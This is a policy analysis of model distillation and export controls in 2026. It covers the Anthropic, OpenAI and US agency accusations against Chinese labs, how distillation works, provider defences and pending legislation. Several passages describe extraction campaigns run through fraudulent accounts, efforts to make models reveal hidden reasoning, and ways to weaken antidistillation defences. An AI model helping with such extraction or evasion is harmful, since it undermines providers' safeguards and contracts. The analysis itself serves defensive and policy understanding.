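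The letter of 26 June avoided most of these difficulties by naming organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Officials could check a short list of known companies, and each company could take responsibility for its own staff, whom it must already identify for payroll and immigration. Laboratories could similarly manage their own foreign researchers through technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans combine staff screening, access limits, training and logs of who has seen what. Khawam and Schnabel recommend them for models that developers use internally, which may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

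## How much capability passes through distillation

A customer who passes every identity check can still save a hosted model's answers and train another model on them. American officials say that Chinese developers do this on an industrial scale, and that it has helped them keep up while using fewer chips. It is hard to measure how much this helps, and export law barely covers the practice.

### Probabilities and written answers

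A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces

loss = −Σ *p*(*v*) × log *q*(*v*),

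where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the teacher is continuing the words "The water was", and gives "cold" a probability of 60 per cent, "icy" 30 per cent and "deep" 10 per cent. Matching probabilities shows the student all three figures at once. A written answer contains only the token the teacher happened to pick, *y*, so the loss becomes

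loss = −log *q*(*y*).

Averaged over a great many answers, the two losses are the same, because the teacher writes "cold" 60 per cent of the time. But the student needs many answers to learn what it could have learned directly from the probabilities.

APIs normally return only text. Some used to return token probabilities too, but many providers have restricted them, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Chinese developers who distil American hosted models are therefore training on written answers, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls synthetic data. The most useful text is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to break a problem into steps. Most American providers now hide the trace or show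 only a summary. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can read both its reasoning and its probabilities.

### What has to follow imitation

Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of tokens of text, which gives it general knowledge. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, they train it on prompts paired with good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded.

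Distilled answers are mostly used in the middle of this process. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and used synthetic data for it, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that they go into supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, with datasets of around a million prompts.

Imitation teaches a student model how another model solved a problem, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning addresses this by training the student on its own attempts, and a stronger model's attempts are a poor substitute. Generating the student's attempts accounts for most of the computing in reinforcement learning, as Interconnects points out, so a developer with millions of distilled answers still needs a lot of chips.

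The distilled answers make reinforcement learning easier to begin. A model that fails all 1,000 attempts at a task has no successes for training to reinforce, but imitating the answers first might give it 20. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that distillation is not essential, however. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently, and a developer can also collect its own model's best attempts and train on those.

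A teacher can also grade a student's work during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude models this way. Lambert doubts it made much difference, because the number of samples was small and using the strongest models as graders would cost too much.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

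| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but its share of the exchanges was tiny. Interconnects calls DeepSeek's 150,000 samples negligible for a full model and says a small team was probably experimenting. The other two companies' exchanges might have contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be plenty of data, since Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within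 24 hours.

Later accusations were larger. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, starting in early July, to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. The people behind it got what they wanted by using the models, without breaking into OpenAI's databases.

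On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot had not replied to Johnson by publication. The dates make a large effect unlikely. Fable had been on sale for three days in June, before the Commerce Department's order, and for at most three weeks in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have used them to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact on Kimi K3, though it could help later models.

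The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI disagreed with this view in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable for Kimi K3. It names six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four that Anthropic had accused, and calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy.

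The agencies may have secret evidence for this, but their public document has some odd details. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, though OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. The document's totals of "billions of tokens" and "millions of exchanges" show that the practice was common, but not how capable the companies' models would have been without it.

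China's government rejected the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for using it. Nobody had condemned the technique itself, and this response doesn't address the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts.

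### The accusers' interests

The American companies that report distillation also lose customers to cheaper Chinese models, and they have lobbied for rules against distillation. Anthropic has a further interest because it supports chip controls. It argued in February that much of China's rapid progress depends on American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as proof that the controls have failed. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the problem. The companies' estimates of how much distillation matters deserve more caution than their counts of the accounts involved.

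*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents an economic model in which a competitor buys answers from an incumbent that has the best AI model. Distillation can cut the incumbent's profits while giving users a better and cheaper alternative. If distillation can be detected, a large enough fine can stop it completely, but the incumbent can then charge monopoly prices. The economic model leaves out national security, the reason governments give for acting.

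The companies' moral position is also awkward, because they trained their own models largely on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and face several lawsuits over it. Millidge sees little difference in kind between distillation and American laboratories' practice of buying experts' worked solutions from companies such as Scale and Mercor. He thinks Chinese laboratories distil from American models because that is cheaper than hiring their own experts.

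### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence that doesn't come from an American AI company or government is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, describes how distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use.

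In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents, then using those plans to help train a smaller model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

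These researchers published what they did, which suggests they saw nothing shameful in it. Their projects were small, and GPT-4o was far from the best American model by 2026. Eight Chinese government agencies also supported distillation in a January 2026 manufacturing policy, as a way to make AI cheaper to run, but the policy does not tell companies to distil American models.

Reuters also reported disagreement on the central question of how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Documents about companies' practices cannot show how much each factor contributed.

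### From a teacher to smaller students

DeepSeek provided some of the clearest public figures in January 2025, when it used its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

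| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The teacher, R1, is much bigger than the table suggests. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas the students use all of theirs.

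The students kept more of R1's ability in some skills than in others. The smallest solved 84 per cent of the MATH problems. On GPQA, where guessing among four choices scores 25 per cent, it scored less than 9 points above chance, while R1 scored 46.5 points above. Small models can store little scientific knowledge, and training on worked solutions does not increase how much they can store. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep its broad range of abilities.

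The table shows what scores a student can reach, but not how much distillation contributed to them. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the Qwen models, and the table has no scores for those models without R1's help. Epoch AI estimates distillation's contribution by how much more pre-training compute the students would have needed to reach the same scores without it. The estimate is several times more for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. This gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test.

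Epoch AI therefore also looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. On other tests, particularly of factual recall, the small models do much worse. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a company get very close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Ten times is roughly the gap in computing between the leading American laboratories and some Chinese ones.

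Epoch AI acknowledges that this estimate is weak. One of its examples measures savings in data and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into savings in compute. Developers may also tune distilled models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the saving look bigger than it is.

There is a further reason for caution. Laboratories spend most of their computing on experiments, and only part of it on training the model they release. If a fraction *f* of a company's computing goes into the work that distillation makes cheaper, and distillation cuts that part by a factor of *s*, then its total needs fall by a factor of

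1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*).

If *f* is 0.3 and *s* is 4, both invented values, the total falls by a factor of only 1.3. Distillation might also make some experiments unnecessary, which would increase *f*. In the earlier worked example, distillation mattered more than halving a rival's chips only if it saved more than a factor of two. A several-fold saving on one training run exceeds that threshold, but a 1.3-fold saving over the whole budget does not.

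### Whether the effect is shrinking

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less useful. Good answers from a stronger model helped a great deal when supervised fine-tuning provided most of the improvement after pre-training, but reinforcement learning now provides a growing share. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. People building open training recipes have had trouble using the newest models and have sometimes got better results from a smaller, unexpected one. Open-weight models are also now so good that developers need Claude or GPT less.

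Millidge agrees that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. In his experience, the usual bottlenecks are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat at and checking its answers reliably, and neither comes from a teacher model's text. He doesn't think losing access to American models would hurt Chinese laboratories much.

Both men know the work well, but they also work on models that benefit from distillation, and neither offers a measurement. Lambert is more positive in places than his conclusion suggests. In February he wrote that data on the scale MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. He still expects distillation to help when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. That would be a real advantage for a company close behind the leader.

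Helen Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She stresses that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip parts of training, but not steal a whole model.

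Two experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring how much capability passes through distillation. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, researchers trained copies of one student model on different material from the same teachers. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), one group of students learned from exact reasoning traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first group generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the advantage remained after light reinforcement learning. So hiding the reasoning does keep some capability from passing to the student. But the experiment compared two kinds of distillation, and covered only coding and security.

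The other experiment comes from CTGT, a company that sells specialised models. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on financial reasoning. A version that learned from its own answers did as well as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese model. At least for this task, practice on suitable problems seems to have mattered more than a better teacher.

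Neither result is much evidence about broad ability. A better test would start with two copies of a pre-trained model, train only one on a stronger model's answers, put both through the same reinforcement learning with the same total computing, and compare them on many unrelated tasks. This would be expensive, but a laboratory that wanted Congress to act could afford it.

The Chinese teacher model that Yu and colleagues used censored its answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing, but the students did not, apparently because they had learned from its answers about finance. Students learn what is in their training data, so Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards is plausible. A developer that collects useful answers about code has no reason to collect refusals as well.

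### Why export controls do not reach the student

Distillation produces a new set of weights, so only answers leave the American company. Some answers may be controlled, but developers who distil mostly want worked mathematics, code and records of a model using tools. Most of that material is not on any control list.

The deleted entry 4E091 came closest to covering distilled models. It counted some of the teacher model's computing toward the student model's total, but only to decide whether exporting the student required a licence. It did not forbid collecting the teacher's answers, and a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the student's finished weights.

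A company that distils a hosted model usually breaks its contract with the provider. The provider then has a reason to close the account, and perhaps to sue if it can find a defendant within reach of an American court. Toner thinks that reconstructing a competitor's training data might also count as improper acquisition of a trade secret. But the provider gives the model's answers to customers openly, which makes it harder to call them secret.

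Distilling an open-weight model does not even breach a contract, provided that the licence allows it. A Chinese laboratory can download gpt-oss, read all its output probabilities and train on them without deceiving anybody. It can do the same with another Chinese company's open model, even if that company distilled Claude to make it, so one company's breach can supply an entire industry with lawful training data.

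Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so limits on chips also limit distillation. Processing 100 billion tokens and then running reinforcement learning does take a lot of computing power. But if distillation lets each chip achieve more, a given number of smuggled or rented chips is also more useful to the company that has them. Interconnects adds that getting into a banned API is far easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of processors, and concludes that Washington would achieve more by restricting chip sales.

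### NSTM-4 and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The White House set out its position on distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, Kratsios claims that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The White House accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. It promises to share information with American companies, develop good practice with them and "explore a range of measures" against foreign offenders, but the memorandum imposes no penalty and creates no licence requirement.

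IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticises it for ignoring chips. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation risk when it decides on chip exports and remote access to chips abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since restricted the remote rental of chips, but distillation risk is not one of its criteria.

Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

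Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill. Within 180 days, officials would have to identify the foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. They would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List. The President could also choose to freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

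The required report might be the most useful part, because it would have to examine how much each company's development depends on distillation. The Entity List is an odd remedy, because it covers only exports, and advanced chips for Chinese laboratories already need licences. If using a hosted model is not an export, listing a company would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to close its account. Blocking sanctions would require that, but they would also cause trouble for American businesses that have built products on the company's open-weight models. Cloud providers worry about the cost of screening their customers under either measure.

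The definition is the hardest part of the bill. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports objections that it relies too much on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could widen a federal offence by changing its terms. Critics proposed requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. The table applies both tests to typical cases.

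| Conduct | Breach of the provider's terms | Account fraud and systematic extraction |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a rival model on millions of answers from false accounts | Yes | Yes |
| A start-up does the same openly, through its own account | Usually | No |
| A university trains a small research model on a few thousand answers | Depends on the terms | No |
| A laboratory trains on an open-weight model whose licence allows it | No | No |
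| A laboratory trains on web pages that happen to contain a chatbot's answers | No | No |

The narrower test is better because it punishes deception without restricting a common research method. But it would not cover a rival that paid for answers through a real subsidiary in a permitted country. Critics also want officials to publish a summary of the evidence against each company they list, because the bill might otherwise let AI companies accuse competitors with little independent checking.

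Congress has not agreed on what counts as a distillation attack. A bill that two House members announced in October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance against such attacks. The institute would first have to define them and distinguish them from the sharing that open-model developers rely on (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

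### Defences and their cost to honest users

Providers can protect themselves without a new law. Many of their defences work at the account level, such as limiting how much each customer can use and finding and closing groups of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI now bans thousands or even tens of thousands of such accounts in a week, according to 新智元. Competing providers could find more by sharing information, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has held them back.

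Closing accounts makes distillation slower and dearer, but the loss of data may hurt less than it seems. Sen and colleagues assume that a student trained on *n* tokens reaches a quality of

*q*<sub>max</sub> − *k* ÷ *n*<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *q*<sub>max</sub> is the best it could ever do, *k* reflects how inefficiently it learns and *t* lies between 0 and 1. If *t* is 0.3, an invented value, a provider that cuts the student's data by nine-tenths only doubles its shortfall.

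Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate use. In a hypothetical example, distillers hold 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and almost 50,000 belonging to honest customers. Companies that send many similar requests, for instance to test software or sort documents, probably look most like distillers.

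Other defences change the answers, most commonly by summarising the reasoning. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal test, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects to summarising because customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have shown the problem.

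Antidistillation sampling goes further by nudging the teacher towards words that will mislead a student. Libon and colleagues tested it on school-level mathematics problems with small models. At the strongest setting they considered practical, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20 per cent, a loss in the teacher that few paying customers would tolerate. Even these results overstate the protection, because the original tests assumed that the student's developer would train on whatever it received. When Libon and colleagues cleaned up the answers before training, the student recovered a significant part of its lost accuracy. They argue that nobody can judge whether such a defence works without stating how many questions the attacker can ask, how many different prompts it has and what the API lets it do.

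The American security agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal.

Watermarks affect users less. The provider slightly biases the model's word choices in a pattern that carries over to a student model and can later identify the teacher. Watermarks can help prove that distillation took place but do not prevent it, and researchers have found ways to remove them both before and after distillation.

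A provider can also keep its best model for itself or for a few trusted customers. That stops distillation of the model almost completely, but the provider loses most of the revenue and ordinary users lose access to the model. Sen and colleagues suggest a commercial alternative, in which the leading company responds to a competitor's distilled model by distilling its own and selling the cheaper version, or threatens to do so. Users keep some of the benefit of competition, and the competitor has less reason to distil. This approach would do little to deter a laboratory whose government wants its own model regardless of cost.

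## Evidence on which control limits a rival today

By late November 2026 the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. Which change matters more depends on whether a rival wants to train a model as good as the leader's, run one for millions of people and AI agents, or carry out a single dangerous task such as a cyberattack. These need very different amounts of computing, so a control that limits one may not affect another.

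### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Individual training runs can differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI puts the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though it labels the second figure speculative. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

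So Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computing. General progress in algorithms explains some of this. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, it would have fallen by a factor of 1.7 to 7 in that time. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 to 7 to be explained by distillation, copied methods, good engineering and errors in the estimates.

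The spending gap could be due to a lack of money rather than export controls. According to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which is very little for a company trying to keep up with OpenAI. But its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. By then it could presumably have raised the money for many more chips, so export controls became a more likely reason for any shortage.

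Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with less computing power to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the answers of the leaders' models, known as distillation. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker company more than it helps the leaders. Copying also helps the leaders, since American companies can study Chinese papers and open models. Even a company that understood a competitor's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the competitor kept improving. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps the weaker company most, but doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Z.AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

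### How many months behind

Several groups express the capability gap in time. Epoch AI has done this for Chinese and American models, and separately for open and closed ones. CAISI did it for DeepSeek V4, which it considered the best Chinese model up to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave the latest figures on 3 December.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
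| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the best American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open model against best closed one, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against leading American models, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro against the best closed model, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
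| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Raschka takes an open model's score on one index and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew by 29 days. It will keep growing until one does. If a developer releases a model every *T* days, each of them *L* days behind on the day of release, and nobody else publishes a better one in between, then

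average lag = *L* + *T* ÷ 2.

With *L* at 64 days and a release every 180 days, a developer can be about two months behind at its closest and 154 days, or about five months, behind on average. This explains much of the difference between Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one shortens its estimate of the lag. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it does better in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must instead score higher outright, which is closer to Raschka's rule, the average lag rises from four months to six.

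The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests. CAISI included two tests with questions that developers could not have trained on, which may be one reason its estimate of the lag is longer.

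Claims that China has already caught up usually rely on scores rather than dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. A gap that small can still represent months of work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a result even more favourable to China, from a second index by the company whose index Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka avoided this second index because its tests change from one version to the next, which makes it better for ranking new models than for dating old scores.

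All these estimates compare models that the public can use. American companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they had not released, so the lead that matters to a government is probably longer than any figure in the table.

Despite the chip controls, Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023, and usually much closer. Raschka's figures for the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody knows how far behind these companies would have been with unlimited chips. But before November 2026 there was little sign that the controls were widening the gap.

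### The delays of November 2026

The most direct evidence on which control limits a rival comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person said the new American limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

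The other company, Moonshot, usually leaves about six months between major models. People familiar with its plans said it expected the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Yam News, a Taiwanese site that summarised the report in Chinese, adds that Moonshot trains on rented computing and prefers foreign suppliers. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027, and computing inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot had already rented more computing in Europe and was planning talks about training on Chinese chips.

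Other reporting suggests how much computing power Moonshot stood to lose. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, seven times the number of B200s that the November rule allows without a licence. If each were only as fast as a B200 and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some twelve times what it took to train Kimi K2.5. A long contract would probably cost less per hour and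 so buy more computing power.

This evidence has weaknesses. All the sources are anonymous, and only one person linked Z.AI's delay to distillation. Neither company answered Reuters' questions. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on, and a first attempt at that scale could easily run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Employees may also prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic for a missed deadline.

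Z.AI's delay has already happened, while Moonshot's is a conditional forecast. The November rule leaves some overseas computing available, since it allows smaller rentals, lets operators apply for licences and does not cover American data centres. It is unlikely to explain much of Z.AI's delay so far, because Z.AI was already close to missing its target when the rule took effect on 19 November, and data-centre operators have until February to apply for licences. Chinese customers might have lost some computing earlier, though, if operators expected the rule.

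Distillation was apparently still working a few weeks before. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported in late October that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new DeepSeek model had both benefited from distilling Astra. This fits OpenAI's internal tests, in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning often succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and almost always failed against its November successor. It also fits the possibility that developers switch to another teacher model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes Moonshot doing that as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Because only two American companies have adopted this defence, it may inconvenience rivals without stopping them.

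Insiders' estimates put the two effects at about the same size. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that losing distillation completely could increase the lag to nine months, an increase of three to six months. For Moonshot, doubling the interval between releases from six months to 12 would add three months to its average lag, by the earlier formula, and six months to its lag just before each release. This assumes that each model is as close to the frontier on release as before, which is generous to a company with fewer chips.

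These figures do not show which control limits a rival more. They come from different companies, and outsiders cannot check either company's calculation. DeepSeek also made its estimate before the November rule, presumably expecting to keep its existing computing power. A developer that loses access to distillation can partly compensate by training its model longer on the model's own attempts, if it has the chips. Losing both distillation and chips at once could therefore cause a longer delay than either estimate suggests. Both controls tightened within weeks of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate using the dates of the next few releases.

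Comparing companies might show which control limits a rival more. If Kimi K4 is late even though Moonshot can still distil Google's models, a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause. If a developer with plenty of chips inside China also falls behind schedule after losing access to the outputs of American models, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. The most useful data would be each company's monthly chip-hours and the share of its training material that came from American models, but neither Moonshot nor Z.AI has a reason to publish these figures.

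### Running a model for many people

A shortage of chips should limit how many people a company can serve, and there is some evidence that it has limited Moonshot. After the company offered Kimi K3 to customers in July 2026, users complained of constant errors. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, describe a service "completely swamped" with users and much slower than OpenAI's, and say demand exceeded what Moonshot could supply. Subscribers to the $200 plan had fewer problems and seemed to get priority.

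A crowded launch is weak evidence of a national shortage, since popular products are often overloaded in their first week. Moonshot had also not yet published the weights, so no other company could share the load. Once the weights are public, a shortage would mostly affect customers in China and anyone who wanted to use Moonshot's own service.

Chinese developers may also have fewer users to serve, which would let them put more of their chips into training. Lambert and Brand point out that none of them has to support anything like ChatGPT's billion users or Anthropic's many business customers. This would explain how companies with so little computing power keep producing good models. But if one of their models suddenly became popular, its developer would have to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

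Prices show no clear sign of scarcity either. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million tokens of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A company short of chips could raise its prices until demand fell to what it could supply, or it might keep them low to win customers and let people wait. Kimi K3's launch looked more like the second case. Moonshot does, however, charge twice as much for a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster.

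Published weights allow a better test, because foreign and Chinese providers can run exactly the same model and anyone could compare their prices, response times and how often they turn customers away. If Chinese providers were consistently slower or more expensive for the same model at the same hour, the shortage of chips would be a likely reason. The chip rental market already provides limited evidence. The Business Times reported that renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7 per cent less by 24 November, and that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. This is consistent with the rule having cut off buyers who wanted the chips, though new supply could also lower prices.

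The limit on running models may weaken sooner than the limit on training them. Lambert and Brand think Chinese chips are especially useful for inference, which would leave more Nvidia chips free for training. Inference is also a large part of reinforcement learning, so more Chinese chips for inference would help with training too.

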